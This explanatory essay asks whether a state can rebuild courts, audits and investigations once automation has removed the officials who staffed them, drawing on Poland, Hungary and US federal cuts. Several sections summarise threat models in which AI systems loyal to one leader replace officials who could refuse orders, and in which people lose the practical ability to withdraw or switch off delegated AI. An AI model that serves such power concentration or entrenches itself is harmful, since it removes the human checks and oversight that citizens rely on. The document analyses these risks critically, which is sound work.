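# Loss of Human Administrative and Enforcement Capacity Through Automation, and Whether It Can Be Reversed

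## The claim and the terms it uses

Governments depend on trained officials to assess taxes, keep court files, pay benefits, investigate fraud and carry out judges' orders. A new government can change what the state does only as far as people know how to do the work. As AI systems take over more of that work, fewer people may be able to do it without them. Some writing on AI and political power raises the worry that this loss could outlast whoever caused it. A later government might want to restore working courts, auditors and investigators and find nobody able to do so.

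A hypothetical country automated its tax audits, court registries and fraud investigations so long ago that the last people to do them by hand have died. A reforming party wins an election after promising to investigate the previous government's friends. The new finance minister wants an audit of a construction firm that the automated system has never selected, and the law lets her order one. But no living official has run an audit without the system, which would mean picking a firm on a hunch, asking for the second set of ledgers, noticing that the invoices are too neat, and defending the finding before a hostile tribunal. The court registry's clerks can read the system's screen but do not know which filings they should refuse, and nobody in the fraud office has ever interviewed a suspect.

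The country is invented, and no real state has automated this far. But the minister gets stuck even though the machines work, the election was fair and the statutes are intact.

The claim behind the story has four premises:

1. Restoring checks on power takes trained people and institutional memory.
2. Automation removes both.
3. Nobody notices the loss while the machines work.
4. Rebuilding takes longer than reformers have.

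Unlike the other premises, the one about noticing is not strictly needed for the conclusion. A state could publish its falling number of auditors every year and still be unable to replace them in time. The premise explains why nobody acted while acting was still easy. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) contains a version of it. The paper argues that people who govern AI tend to ask whether a given decision was accurate, was biased or mishandled private data, while the public can slowly lose its ability to understand decisions without any single decision being bad.

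The claim depends mostly on the premise that restoring human capacity takes trained people. The missing staff would matter much less if AI could do the restoring itself, or if it could help overseers understand complex government again, as *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes.

### The vocabulary

*State capacity* is a state's ability to carry out its decisions, here mainly through trained staff, records and working routines. It includes *administrative capacity*, the ability to decide cases, keep records, collect taxes and pay benefits, and *enforcement capacity*, the ability to investigate, prosecute, police and carry out court orders. A state needs both, since a tax audit achieves little if the state cannot make the taxpayer pay.

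State capacity can serve anyone, and a dictatorship may have plenty of it. A *check* is a body or practice that can stop, correct or expose those in power, such as a court, an auditor, or an official's refusal of an unlawful order. Checks depend on state capacity, and an audit office without auditors is a check only on paper. *Restoration* therefore means making a check work again in practice after someone has disabled it. Repealing a bad statute, which a parliament can do in an afternoon, may be the easy part of restoration.

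*Institutional memory* is what an organisation knows about its own work, held in people, records, routines and software. Automation need not reduce the total, and the automated tax office may well hold more records than its predecessor did. The concern is the share that people used to hold, because much of it was *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people acquire by practice and written instructions do not fully convey. The hunch about the construction firm is an example. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026), a paper on AI assistants for public case workers, traces those workers' expertise to long practice and raises the possibility that a very capable assistant could erode it. This is a conjecture from neighbouring research, unsupported by any test on case workers.

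People and organisations lose know-how in separate ways. *Deskilling* is when a person loses the ability to do a task because a machine now does it. *Organisational forgetting* is the measurable decline of an organisation's know-how when it produces less or loses staff. An office can lose the ability to run an audit when its auditors leave for other jobs, even if they are all as skilled as before.

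Whether the service can relearn the work depends on who is left to teach it and where beginners can practise. The *training pipeline* consists of the junior posts, schools and supervisors through which novices become experienced officials. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that this pipeline is vulnerable because people in many fields build expertise by repeating narrow tasks, which are the most likely to go to AI agents first. The *trained reserve* is everyone outside the service who could still do the work, including dismissed, retired and foreign officials. The minister's country has no domestic reserve, so she would have to look abroad.

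### Irreversible in principle and in practice

A loss is absolutely irreversible if no route back exists. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) describes a model in which this can happen. Workers either use AI or work without it, and they change their behaviour by imitating peers. Once everyone has lost the skill, nobody is left working without AI for others to copy, so the system stops changing. This result depends partly on the model's assumption that no worker ever stops using AI unprompted to see what happens. Real states have old manuals, foreign advisers and novices who can learn from their mistakes. People invented tax auditing without anyone to copy, and they could presumably do it again.

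So absolute irreversibility is a poor description of what might happen to a state, and the four premises do not need it. They need *practical irreversibility*, which compares two lengths of time. *Rebuild time* is the number of years from the decision to restore a capacity until it performs at a stated level. The *reform window* is the period during which people who want to restore checks hold enough power to do so. A loss is practically irreversible when

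rebuild time > reform window,

even though restoration remains possible in principle.

This example uses invented numbers and a more favorable starting point than the minister's. A tax office needs 400 auditors who can lead a contested case. A novice needs three years under an experienced auditor to reach that standard, and each experienced auditor can train four novices at a time. If 25 retired auditors come back to teach, they will have trained 100 new auditors by the end of year three. All 125 then teach, and another 500 auditors finish training at the end of year six. The office doesn't reach its target until then, so its rebuild time is six years. That is longer than a four-year parliamentary term, so under the test the loss is practically irreversible. If 100 retired auditors had come back, they would have trained all 400 in three years, within the term.

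The result depends on the level at which the office counts as restored. If that level is 100 auditors, the 25 retirees are enough and rebuild time drops to three years. A claim that a loss is practically irreversible therefore needs a stated standard of performance, because almost any loss looks reversible under a low standard.

The window is harder to estimate because nobody knows its length in advance. Re-election would extend the four years to eight, which is enough for the same six-year rebuild, but a lost confidence vote could end the window after one year. In a real case, the test should probably be how likely the window is to stay open for as long as the rebuild takes.

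Missing one window does not show that the loss is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026), an analysis of routes to extinction, civilisational collapse and permanent disempowerment, holds that if recovery has not happened by some date, an assessment should report exactly that, and that a claim of permanence needs a further account of why realistic routes back would stay closed. In the tax example, that account would have to cover what the next government does with the 125 auditors in post when the term ends. If it keeps them in post, a second reforming government starts well ahead of the first. If it dismisses them, they join the trained reserve for as long as they remember the work. A string of failures begins to look permanent only if each window closes without leaving any capacity for the next attempt.

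Capacity that seems slow to rebuild may also still be declining. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, distinguishes slow adjustment from structural hysteresis, in which capacity has fallen so low that it keeps declining even after AI use returns to its old level. A service in either condition could fail a four-year test. A service that is merely slow will recover if people go back to doing the work and wait, but under hysteresis somebody has to pay for deliberate retraining or otherwise change the conditions under which skill grows. Battu's result is theoretical and assumes that rebuilding gets easier the more competence is already present. That seems plausible for offices where experienced staff train new ones, but the paper does not measure it there.

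### Refusing an order and rebuilding a check

Much of the writing on AI and political power concerns officials who can refuse orders today. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that even dictators need soldiers to use force and civil servants to carry out government action, and that this need spreads power around. A leader who could replace these people with AI systems loyal to him alone would no longer have to win them over, and strikes or civil disobedience might lose their effect. The scenario assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in the relevant fields and can do physical as well as cognitive work.

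The ability to refuse and the ability to rebuild a lost check are different safeguards, and a state can have either without the other. A police force might keep one human commander to approve every arrest its system proposes. She can still refuse, but she and everyone else in the force may have no idea how to train a detective. If a government dismissed ten thousand investigators last month and replaced them with software, nobody in post can refuse anything. But almost all of the investigators' knowledge still exists, and a new government could rehire many of them within weeks.

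The power to refuse is lost the day the official leaves, while the ability to rebuild declines over years as former staff forget, retire and die, and as the junior posts that would have produced their successors stay empty. Protecting the power to refuse requires keeping people in the chain of command with real authority to stop things. A state could protect the ability to rebuild without giving anyone a veto, by keeping enough people in practice inside the service or outside it.

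The four premises are about the rebuilder. Arguments in the literature that establish only the loss of refusal can be misread as also establishing the loss of rebuilding.

### How far the existing arguments reach

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest case for worry about automated states. It argues that states serve human interests partly through explicit means such as voting, and partly because they cannot function without people. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers, clerks and judges, who can withhold their work or use their discretion. The paper compares automated states to rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and can give their citizens less attention. AI could reduce states' dependence on people for tax revenue, security and the legal system all at once. Governments would go along with this, the paper argues, because rival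 states are automating, machines are cheaper and more consistent than clerks, and an AI system under government control builds no power base of its own and does not object on grounds of conscience.

That gives good support to the idea that states will want to replace their officials, which is about half of the premise that automation removes trained people and memory. Kulveit and colleagues come close to the other half when they discuss the economy. They argue that once a task looks like a candidate for automation, firms and individuals stop investing in the human ability to do it, even before any machine has taken over. By the same reasoning, people would stop training for the civil service. Kulveit and colleagues also describe how an automated state might show lower crime, less petty corruption and better services while citizens lose influence over it. This resembles the premise that nobody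 notices, but it concerns a loss of influence rather than a loss of skill, and the two could happen at different times.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument fits the claim less well on irreversibility. They call the possible loss "effectively irreversible" because people would have little leverage over a state that no longer needs them, and the state would have little reason to give power back. Under those conditions, a reforming party may never win an election. The claim about rebuilding assumes that the party has already won, and concerns whether it could then rebuild. That depends more on how long training takes and how scarce teachers are than on incentives, and the leverage argument includes no estimate of either.

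Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, start from a transfer of power in a working democracy. They wrote in February 2025, when the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting group under Elon Musk, was reportedly planning to replace federal staff with AI. They point out that executive orders often have no real effect until public servants change what they do, and that the number and continuity of those servants act as "ballast" against sudden change. Replacing tens of thousands of people is a huge undertaking, whereas a leader could turn an AI-run immigration or regulatory agency against new targets with a single edit to the system's instructions.

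Ballast is mostly about refusal and delay, so the article applies only indirectly to the rebuilder. It does support the premise that checks depend on trained people, because it shows discretion spread across many career officials who outlast presidents. It does not cover how long replacing them would take once they had gone. Schneier and Sanders also concede that an automated government could let new leaders carry out voters' wishes quickly, which weakens the premise that reformers run out of time. On this view, the finance minister should be able to simply rewrite the audit system's instructions on her first morning.

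She probably should edit the system's instructions, and for some purposes that would work. If the old government had told the system to skip certain firms, she could delete the exemption. But the tax system would then obey her, and a check on her own government requires someone outside her control who can tell whether the new instructions are lawful and whether the system follows them. Editing the instructions does not provide that person. The concession therefore weakens the claim most where reformers want different decisions, and rather less where they want independent scrutiny.

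The October 2026 paper by Sienicki and Sienicki comes closest to the claim about rebuilding. They count heavy delegation to machines as permanent disempowerment only if people lose meaningful influence and realistic means of restoring it are gone for good. In their notation, $H_{\text{agency}}(t)$ is how much effective influence people have at a given time, on a notional scale from 0 to 1. $Q_{\text{agency}}$ is the probability that people keep or regain that influence, given some hazardous process, so $1 - Q_{\text{agency}}$ is the probability of permanent loss. A country could have a low $H_{\text{agency}}$ and a high $Q_{\text{agency}}$ if, for instance, its government had automated everything last year and all the dismissed officials were still around. The reverse might be true of a country whose human officials still run things but are all close to retirement and have no juniors to succeed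 them.

They also argue that an organisation may keep the legal authority to switch a system off, and physical access to it, yet be unable to do so because it has no workable alternative. As people lose the knowledge and organisational capacity to operate without the system, their nominal right to withdraw matters less than whether they can reverse the delegation in practice. They list protections, including retained expertise and independent infrastructure, and add that these may have to be in place well before any crisis.

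This supports the premise that restoration depends on surviving people and knowledge, and it gives the idea of practical irreversibility a credible precedent. The rest of Sienicki and Sienicki's argument concerns what would follow if expertise disappeared, and they describe their framework as conceptual, with no calibrated scales. Their argument leaves open the empirical questions of whether automation actually strips an office of its expertise and how many years a tax authority or a court would need to regain it.

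## Why restoring checks on rulers takes trained staff

Those two questions matter only if checks on power need trained people. A lawsuit against the government is a good test of this, because several offices have to act on a ruling before it changes anything outside the courtroom.

### A judgment against a ministry

Suppose a pensions ministry cuts the pensions of 30,000 widows by changing a formula in an internal circular, and one of the widows sues. Procedure varies between countries, but most legal systems have some version of each step in such a case.

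The widow's claim goes first to the court registry, where a clerk checks that she has sued the right body in time, opens a file, notifies the ministry and asks for its records. Software can do much of this, and it counts days at least as well as a clerk. The clerk's experience matters in unusual cases, such as when a claim names the wrong department although the intended one is obvious, or when the ministry's file skips from page 40 to page 58. If nobody catches these problems, the widow loses on a formality or the judge decides her case on a file that the defendant has edited.

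The judge has to work out whether the circular was lawful, usually with better lawyers arguing for the ministry than for the widow. She also has to write the order, which takes skill, because an order to "reconsider" the pension lets the ministry arrive at the same figure again. She can prevent this by ordering the ministry to recalculate the pension under the old formula and pay the difference by 1 March. If the judge doesn't know how ministries evade orders, the widow may win her case and still not receive the money.

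A court officer then serves the order, which means delivering it and recording who received it and when. The deadlines for appeal and payment usually run from that date, and without the record the ministry can claim that the order never arrived.

Suppose 1 March passes and the ministry has not paid. A bailiff could seize a private debtor's bank account, with police help if the debtor blocked the door. But many countries restrict the seizure of state property, so the widow may have to rely on fines, on proceedings against a named official, or on a treasury officer who releases money because a court has ordered it. The government pays most of these people. Alexander Hamilton wrote in *Federalist* No. 78 (1788) that courts depend on the executive even to make their judgments effective.

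The ministry can obey the judgment by paying only the widow who sued, which leaves the other 29,999 no better off. An auditor who samples pension files can find out whether the ministry has done this or has dropped the circular. Without an auditor, the ministry can keep nearly all of the savings.

This check fails if any one of these steps fails, so good judges cannot make up for a missing bailiff. Automation could therefore disable the check by removing trained staff from a single office, but a government that wanted to restore it would need every office to work.

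A corruption investigation has a similar chain, except that somebody has to start it without a complaint from a victim. A financial analyst notices that the state paid twice the market price for a road. An investigator persuades the contractor's bookkeeper to talk, a judge authorises a search, and a prosecutor decides whether the evidence would survive a trial. Without the analyst the case never starts, without the investigator it has no witness, and without a competent prosecutor the defence gets the evidence thrown out.

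### Rulers who depend on their officials

Rulers' need for trained officials was recognized long before AI. The German sociologist Max Weber argued in *Economy and Society* (1922) that modern administration is rule through knowledge. Officials know the files and procedures, and a ruler is an amateur by comparison. This applies to a reforming minister as much as to a dictator, so it supports the premise that restoring checks on rulers takes trained staff.

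But Weber did not think trained officials would restrain a ruler. He observed that a well-ordered bureaucracy keeps working for whoever controls it, and that an occupying army only has to replace the people at the top. In his lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), he said a good official may object to an order but, if his superior insists, should carry it out as if he agreed with it.

Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same dependence. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), he traced a ruler's power to six sources: authority, human resources, skills and knowledge, psychological and ideological factors, material resources, and the ability to punish. All six depend on people's cooperation, and punishment depends on police who obey. If enough people stop cooperating, the ruler loses power. His 198 methods of resistance include stalling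 by officials, non-cooperation by judges and deliberate inefficiency by police.

Tokson (2025) argues in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* that automated policing would make rulers less dependent on people to enforce their orders. A largely automated force needs far fewer people, so a commander who wants a monopoly of force in an area has fewer officers to enlist. At the extreme, one person in control of the system could dominate the area without any human supporters. Tokson adds that machines would carry out orders without hesitation, unlike the soldiers President Yoon Suk Yeol sent to the National Assembly in Seoul when he declared martial law in 2024. Staff and legislators barricaded the doors and pushed the soldiers back, and the soldiers did not shoot. One soldier pointed his rifle at an opposition spokeswoman but backed down when she asked whether he was ashamed.

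The one-person police force is a projection. Some of the Chinese patrol robots Tokson describes can recognise a wanted person and follow him, but only until human officers arrive. Today's systems seem to replace surveillance staff more than arresting officers, since camera software lets a department monitor a large area without paying officers to view the footage. Tokson also assumes that the machines obey whoever commands them, which would not hold for AI systems that refuse unlawful orders. But he is still right that if a crackdown takes 50 people instead of 5,000, the commander can pick the 50 most loyal.

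### Whether human enforcers refuse

The loss of human enforcers matters less if they would have obeyed orders anyway. Evidence is scarce because armies seldom let researchers question soldiers. For *Military Repression and Restraint in Algeria*, Grewal (2023) instead recruited respondents through Facebook advertisements. The advertisements ran from April 2019 to February 2020, during the Hirak, a peaceful mass movement whose protests had pushed President Abdelaziz Bouteflika out of office. Of the 18,744 Algerians who completed the survey, 3,993 said they had military experience. Grewal dropped those who failed a question about ranks, gave inconsistent answers or did not state their rank. That left 2,235 people, about a third of them on active duty.

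He asked what "the military" would do if ordered to repress the protesters. Of the respondents, 73.5% expected it to refuse, 10.5% expected it to agree, and the rest were neutral.

These answers are expectations about other people, and the respondents are unlikely to be representative of the army. Grewal asked about others partly because soldiers might not admit to a stranger that they would disobey. But the answers are consistent with the army not firing on the protesters in a year of weekly marches. They also suggest that expected refusal can work as a check, because generals who think their troops will disobey have a good reason not to give the order.

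The survey included an experiment with 1,659 of the respondents. Some first read a reminder of the protesters' chant that the army and the people are brothers. The reminder made conscripts about 10 percentage points more likely to expect restraint, and volunteers about 8 points less likely, compared with a group that read nothing. Another group read that opposition figures had called for democratic control of the armed forces, which made officers expect more repression.

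The result for conscripts complicates the idea that restoring checks takes trained staff, because Algerian conscripts serve for only twelve months. Their value as a check comes from their ties to the people in the street and owes little to professional training. Knowing the law may also help, but a little knowledge can be enough to change what soldiers say. Air Force Times' *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (2025) describes a survey in which reminding American troops that shooting civilians violates international law raised their stated willingness to disobey by 8 points. A government that inherited an automated riot force could perhaps restore this check in a year or two by recruiting ordinary people, but it could not produce experienced judges that way.

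### Full offices that check nobody

Algeria also provides evidence against treating trained staff as a safeguard. The army that held back in 2019 had killed hundreds of people when it crushed protests in 1988. During the Hirak, the police arrested hundreds of protesters, and Grewal notes that police forces regularly agree to repress. The 72 respondents with Western military training were more supportive of repression than the others. That group is small, but the result does not support the idea that professional training produces restraint.

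A fully staffed office can also fail to check a ruler, as Hungary's prosecutor's office did under Prime Minister Viktor Orbán. Péter Polt, a founding member of the ruling party, Fidesz, was prosecutor general from 2010 to 2025. *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (Scheppele, 2026) reports that he never prosecuted anyone in Orbán's circle in those years, however visible the corruption was.

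Trained staff may therefore be necessary for restoring checks on rulers, but they are not enough. They can also be an obstacle, because a reforming government that inherits prosecutors loyal to the previous rulers has to remove people before it can appoint new ones.

### Poland since December 2023

In Poland, efforts to restore judicial independence stalled even though the country still had judges. The Law and Justice party (PiS), which governed from 2015 to 2023, had changed the National Council of the Judiciary, the body that nominates judges, so that politicians chose most of its members. Poland's Supreme Court and the European Court of Human Rights both found that the council was no longer independent. About 3,000 judges owe their appointments to the changed council, and their status and rulings are in dispute.

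Donald Tusk's coalition took office in December 2023 with a promise to repair the courts. But the president can veto its bills, and it lacks the 60% of parliamentary votes needed to override him. In February 2026, President Karol Nawrocki vetoed a bill under which judges alone would nominate the council's members. He called it unconstitutional and said the government could use it to remove judges it feared (Free Malaysia Today, *Poland's president vetoes bill restoring courts' independence*, 2026). He later vetoed a second bill, which would have settled the status of the 3,000 judges, arguing that it would "divide judges into better and worse" and undermine his constitutional power to appoint them (Notes from Poland, *Poland's president vetoes government bill to resolve status of illegitimately appointed judges*, 2026).

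Poland's president can also block a court by leaving its seats empty. Parliament elected Maciej Berek, a former minister in Tusk's government, to the Constitutional Tribunal on 4 September 2026. A month later, President Nawrocki had still not set a date for Berek's oath and was asking for documents about Berek's legal experience, according to Népszava's *Karol Nawrocki tovább blokkolja a lengyel alkotmánybíróság új tagjainak hivatalba lépését* (2026). In November, Tusk was publicly pressing the president to confirm judges, Euronews' *Polish PM urges president to confirm judges amid constitutional crisis* (2026) reported.

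These disputes are about who may appoint judges and whose appointments count, not about a shortage of people who know how to run a court. Scheppele judges that the coalition has made only modest gains three years into a four-year term. A state can evidently miss its chance to reform even when its staff have kept their skills, so a failed restoration is weak evidence of lost skill unless someone has first ruled out the legal explanation.

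### Hungary since April 2026

Power changed hands in Hungary after Péter Magyar's Tisza party won the election of 12 April 2026 with 54% of the vote, which the electoral system turned into about 70% of the seats (Sadurski 2026, *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*). Amending the constitution takes two-thirds of the seats, so Magyar had the legal power that Tusk lacks.

Scheppele, writing before the main reforms passed, still expected something like the Polish deadlock and thought the most important laws would almost certainly stall. Orbán had placed loyalists in key posts for terms of up to twelve years. Two members of a three-person fiscal council could have blocked the annual budget, and the president could then have dissolved parliament.

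They went through quickly. A constitutional amendment in mid-July ended the president's term, abolished the council's budget veto and reintroduced an age limit of 70 for the Constitutional Court, according to *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026), an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW. Four of the court's fifteen judges lost their seats, including Polt, who had become its president a year earlier. Polt's successor as prosecutor general resigned under pressure from Magyar. Parliament then elected András Baka as head of state, according to The Bulwark's *What Does Hungary's New President Mean for Its Post-Orbán Future?* Orbán had forced Baka out as head of the highest court in 2011, so one of Hungary's trained officials was still available fifteen years after losing his post.

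Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) objected that the government gave the public only five days to comment and removed senior office-holders without due process. It compared the age limit to one that Fidesz used in 2011 to push out senior judges. Sadurski worries that Magyar is using Fidesz's supermajority methods against it. Judges who have just watched a two-thirds majority remove four colleagues may be careful about ruling against it, so the court may not have fully become a check again.

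Scheppele remarks that no reformer arrives with a "spare government" or a spare judiciary. Magyar had to work with the government he inherited. After the election, employees of institutions from public broadcasting to the security services wrote to his team and offered to restore those institutions. Orbán's people had ordered documents shredded, but scanned copies leaked from one ministry after another because someone there had recognised which papers mattered and disobeyed.

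Hungary's new anti-corruption agency, the National Asset Recovery and Protection Office, shows roughly how fast a check on rulers can hire staff. A dozen prosecutors and investigators had accepted its job offers by 1 September (Simon, 2026, *Már egy tucat ügyész és nyomozó fogadta el az NVVH állásajánlatát*). In early December, its head told AFP that the office had existed only on paper three months before. By the time of the interview, it had about 60 staff and was aiming for 160 (Boursorama, 2026, *Hongrie : la cheffe de l'agence anticorruption veut empêcher le retour de "l'autocratie"*). It had seized €17.7 million in cash in an investigation of a former minister. Orbán denies wrongdoing and calls the office an instrument of political persecution. All four of its investigations came from other bodies in September (24hod.sk, 2026, *Nová šéfka protikorupčného úradu chce rozložiť systém vybudovaný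 Orbánom*), and the cases still have to hold up in court.

Hiring sixty people in three months is fast. Hungary's office could do it once the legal route was open because the country already had trained prosecutors and financial investigators. The finance minister in the invented country could have passed the same law and received no qualified applications. Hungary therefore gives the premise some support, but it is a single case, and neither Hungary nor Poland had replaced its officials with automation.

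Scheppele cites research by Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr which found that 90% of democracies that recovered from autocratic capture in the last thirty years had another autocratic episode within five years. The reasons seem to have little to do with skill. Human officials ran all of these states, so reformers already had little time before AI could have made rebuilding slower.

### Which checks need how many people

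Some checks need almost no trained staff. Hungary's parliament barred anyone from serving as prime minister for more than eight years, which rules out Orbán's return to the post. This took only votes and competent drafting. Such a rule works when a breach would be obvious to everyone. It does little to help the widows, because someone has to open the pension files to discover a breach.

Other checks need a small number of very good people. A constitutional court has perhaps fifteen judges, and Hungary's anti-corruption office started work with a few dozen staff. Even a heavily automated state could keep that many, or it could borrow some from abroad. Hungary, for example, is joining the European Public Prosecutor's Office, whose prosecutors investigate the misuse of EU money. But small bodies can handle only a few cases at a time, and they rely on larger bodies. The Hungarian office began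 with files that other investigators had opened, and if a constitutional court strikes down a pension circular, someone still has to recalculate 30,000 pensions.

Trained staff are most clearly needed for checks that have to reach thousands of ordinary cases, such as tax audits, local courts, criminal investigation and monitoring whether ministries obey judgments. These checks require many experienced people, and neither a new statute nor a handful of experts can replace them. Soldiers and police can also check a ruler by refusing orders. That takes large numbers of people too, but much less training, so a state could probably restore it sooner.

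A government that inherited fifteen good judges and sixty good investigators, with software doing every other job, could probably put a former minister on trial. It would find it much harder to check whether the pensions ministry was paying 30,000 widows what the court had ordered.

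## How automation reduces the number of trained officials

A state can end up with software doing nearly every job without deciding to get rid of its officials. Offices shrink through mass dismissal, but also when nobody replaces the people who retire, when managers stop hiring beginners, or when a contractor's staff learn the work instead of the government's own.

### Four routes

*Dismissal after a system goes live* usually starts with a business case. For example, a ministry wants software to decide housing benefit claims, and the treasury funds it on the promise that salary costs will fall. Caseworkers and the software process the same claims for a few months and mostly reach the same decisions. The ministry then switches to the software and dismisses the caseworkers by the promised date, whether or not the software can handle unusual claims. Denmark cut its debt collectors earlier, in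 anticipation of a system that later failed. Dismissal empties an office quickly, but it also leaves a large pool of trained former staff who could be rehired.

*Attrition under a hiring freeze* reduces staff more slowly than dismissals do. People retire, move away or find better pay, and the office may not replace them. Managers give the leftover work to software because nobody else is available to do it. If the work gets done, the empty post looks unnecessary and is abolished in the next budget. An office of 1,000 people that loses 6% of its staff each year without replacing them has about 540 left after ten years, even if it dismisses no one.

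*Closure of junior posts* can happen while an office keeps all its experienced officials. Once software handles the simple cases that beginners learn on, managers have little work for trainees and stop recruiting them.

A hiring stop takes years to reduce the number of experienced officials. Suppose a court registry hires ten clerks a year and each stays for thirty years, so it has 300 clerks, 200 of them with at least ten years' experience. If it stops hiring, it still has 200 experienced clerks ten years later, because clerks hired before the stop keep reaching the ten-year mark. Without new hires, it then loses ten a year and has none left by year 30. If it resumes hiring at the old rate in year 10, the number of experienced clerks still falls to 100 by year 20, stays there for a decade, and returns to 200 only in year 40. A manager who counted only experienced clerks would see no decline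 during the first ten years, when hiring could still have prevented it.

*Transfer of know-how to a vendor* does not necessarily reduce the number of officials at first. The vendor's engineers interview the officials who do the work and write the rules they follow into software. When the law changes, the vendor updates the software, and officials lose practice in working out how the new law applies to difficult cases. As these officials retire, the people who can explain the system increasingly work for the vendor. A later government might be able to hire those people or buy their help, but someone who knows how the software scores a tax return may not know how to question the taxpayer.

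Dismissal is hard to hide because it happens on a known date and gives identifiable people reason to strike or sue. The other ways of reducing staff attract much less attention. Under a hiring freeze, each person leaves for their own reasons. Closing junior posts mainly hurts people who would have applied, and they never find out that they would have got the job. A vendor contract appears in the budget as a software purchase. If the service keeps running, the public has no reason to complain either.

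### Departures and hires in the United States

The American government lost many trained people in 2025. In November, Scott Kupor, director of the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), wrote that about 317,000 employees had left that year and roughly 68,000 had joined, according to IT Brew's *The federal government keeps making AI partnerships. Now what?* OPM called this the largest reduction of the federal workforce in American history and said that more than 90% of those who left did so through voluntary programmes or natural attrition.

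Bloomberg Government's *Federal Workforce's Toll After a Year of DOGE and Trump* (2025) reports a breakdown that Kupor gave in December. About 24,000 people left involuntarily, 17,000 of them in formal layoffs. Another 21,000 took early retirement or buyouts, and 129,000 left through what OPM called routine attrition. Most of the rest took the Deferred Resignation Program, which gave people months of paid leave if they agreed to resign.

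Some of these departures were only partly voluntary. KSL's *Federal workforce drops to lowest level in at least a decade* reports that the email offering staff the buyout said the administration could not give "full assurance" that their jobs would survive. Still, layoffs made up only about 5% of the departures, so even in a year of open political conflict over the civil service, the government could shed most of the people it wanted to shed without dismissing them.

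The figures for the full year are higher. Pew Research Center's *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump's first year back in office* (2026) uses official data to report 348,219 departures and 116,912 hires, with the workforce falling from 2.31 million to 2.07 million. December alone probably can't explain the difference in hires, so the two counts may cover different groups. Agencies did not refill the posts in 2026. OPM's *Workforce Changes*, with data to September 2026 and some defence figures still missing, shows a net loss of 258,108 employees since 20 January 2025.

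Automation explains little of the fall in the federal workforce. OPM attributes the fall to the administration's hiring freeze, early retirement incentives, layoffs and deferred resignations. The motive was political and to some extent fiscal, although KSL reports that spending on federal salaries was 3% higher than in the same period under President Biden.

The losses were also uneven. According to Pew Research Center, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, lost 18% of its staff in 2025, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau lost 29%. The government had 6,608 fewer general attorneys and 4,309 fewer tax examiners, while Immigration and Customs Enforcement grew by 36%, to 28,272 people. A state can therefore lose much of its capacity to scrutinise money and firms while its capacity to detain people grows, a difference that total headcount does not show.

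### Which levels of experience emptied

The share of federal workers with less than two years' experience fell from 16.2% to 10.3% in 2025, according to Pew Research Center. Multiplying those shares by the workforce totals gives a fall from about 375,000 people to about 214,000. That drop of roughly 161,000 equals two-thirds of the total decline in the workforce.

The number of beginners fell by 161,000 partly because many passed the two-year mark, as some do every year, and too few new people replaced them. The administration also told cabinet secretaries to dismiss employees who were new to their roles, KSL reports, and thousands left in the following weeks. The Contrarian's *The Right Path to a New Generation of Public Servants*, an opinion piece, says the government abandoned the Presidential Management Fellows Program, long a main route into the service for people with advanced degrees.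 Employees under 30 made up 7.9% of the federal workforce in January 2026, down from 8.9% in September 2024. They made up 19.4% of the American labour force as a whole.

The United States has closed many of its junior posts for reasons other than software. The government is still recruiting young people, however. It has created the US Tech Force, which aims to bring in about 1,000 engineers, and the first started work in May 2026, according to WTOP's *OPM chief touts hiring push after 300,000 worker departures last year* (2026). Their terms last two years, which is less time than it takes to train an auditor in the earlier example. Unless many stay on, the programme will provide technical help but few experienced officials.

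Don Kettl, a scholar of public administration, found in *The number of federal employees is down* (2026) that grades 9 to 15 of the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale, had 16% fewer people than at the end of 2024. Most specialists are in these grades. The workforce as a whole shrank by 13%. Among these specialists, those with the longest experience left at the highest rate.

Kettl's result seems to conflict with Pew Research Center's finding that the cuts fell hardest on the inexperienced. Both can be true, because Kettl's result describes who left the specialist grades, while Pew's describes the mix of people who remain. OPM lost many experienced and many young employees. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that OPM's staff fell by 35% between the end of 2024 and March 2026. MeriTalk's *GAO Warns OPM Workforce Cuts Could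 Worsen Longstanding Skills Gaps* reports that 57% of those who left had at least 11 years of federal service, and that 41% of employees under 30 also left. Such losses leave mid-career staff to do the work and train newer colleagues.

Agencies have replaced some of the people who took deferred resignation. *The replacement gap* (Partnership for Public Service, 2026) matched 20,557 of them to people whom agencies had hired by June 2026 into the same occupation and the same part of the same agency. OPM disputed the analysis and said that about 85% of the resignations had led to no replacement, according to *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs* (Newhouse, 2026). The two figures are largely consistent, since 20,557 is about 15% of the 141,084 people who took the offer. OPM sees the other 85% as a saving, but they would be a shortfall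 for anyone who later wanted people to do the work again.

The replacements started an average of 1.4 grades below the people who had left, and the gap was wider for criminal investigators. New staff normally start below the veterans they replace, so the gap is weaker evidence of lost expertise than it looks. Still, it suggests that the jobs were filled faster than the lost experience was replaced.

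### AI after the cuts

The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages the government's buildings and much of its purchasing, combined staff cuts with automation in 2025. In February, its acting head, Stephen Ehikian, was planning layoffs and wanted to use AI to reduce headcount. Some employees had to tell their supervisors how the technology could take over their work, according to Nextgov's *GSA takes 'sledgehammer' to workforce with planned layoffs* (2025). In March, he presented a new chatbot to the remaining staff as part of a "build back phase" that followed a "slimming down phase," according to Washington Technology's *GSA to 'quadruple' in size to centralize procurement across the government* (2025). GSA ended the year with 10,346 employees, 23% fewer than at the start.

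The intention to replace people with AI existed early on. But most people left before anyone had shown that a system could do their jobs, so GSA is a poor example of dismissal after a system goes live.

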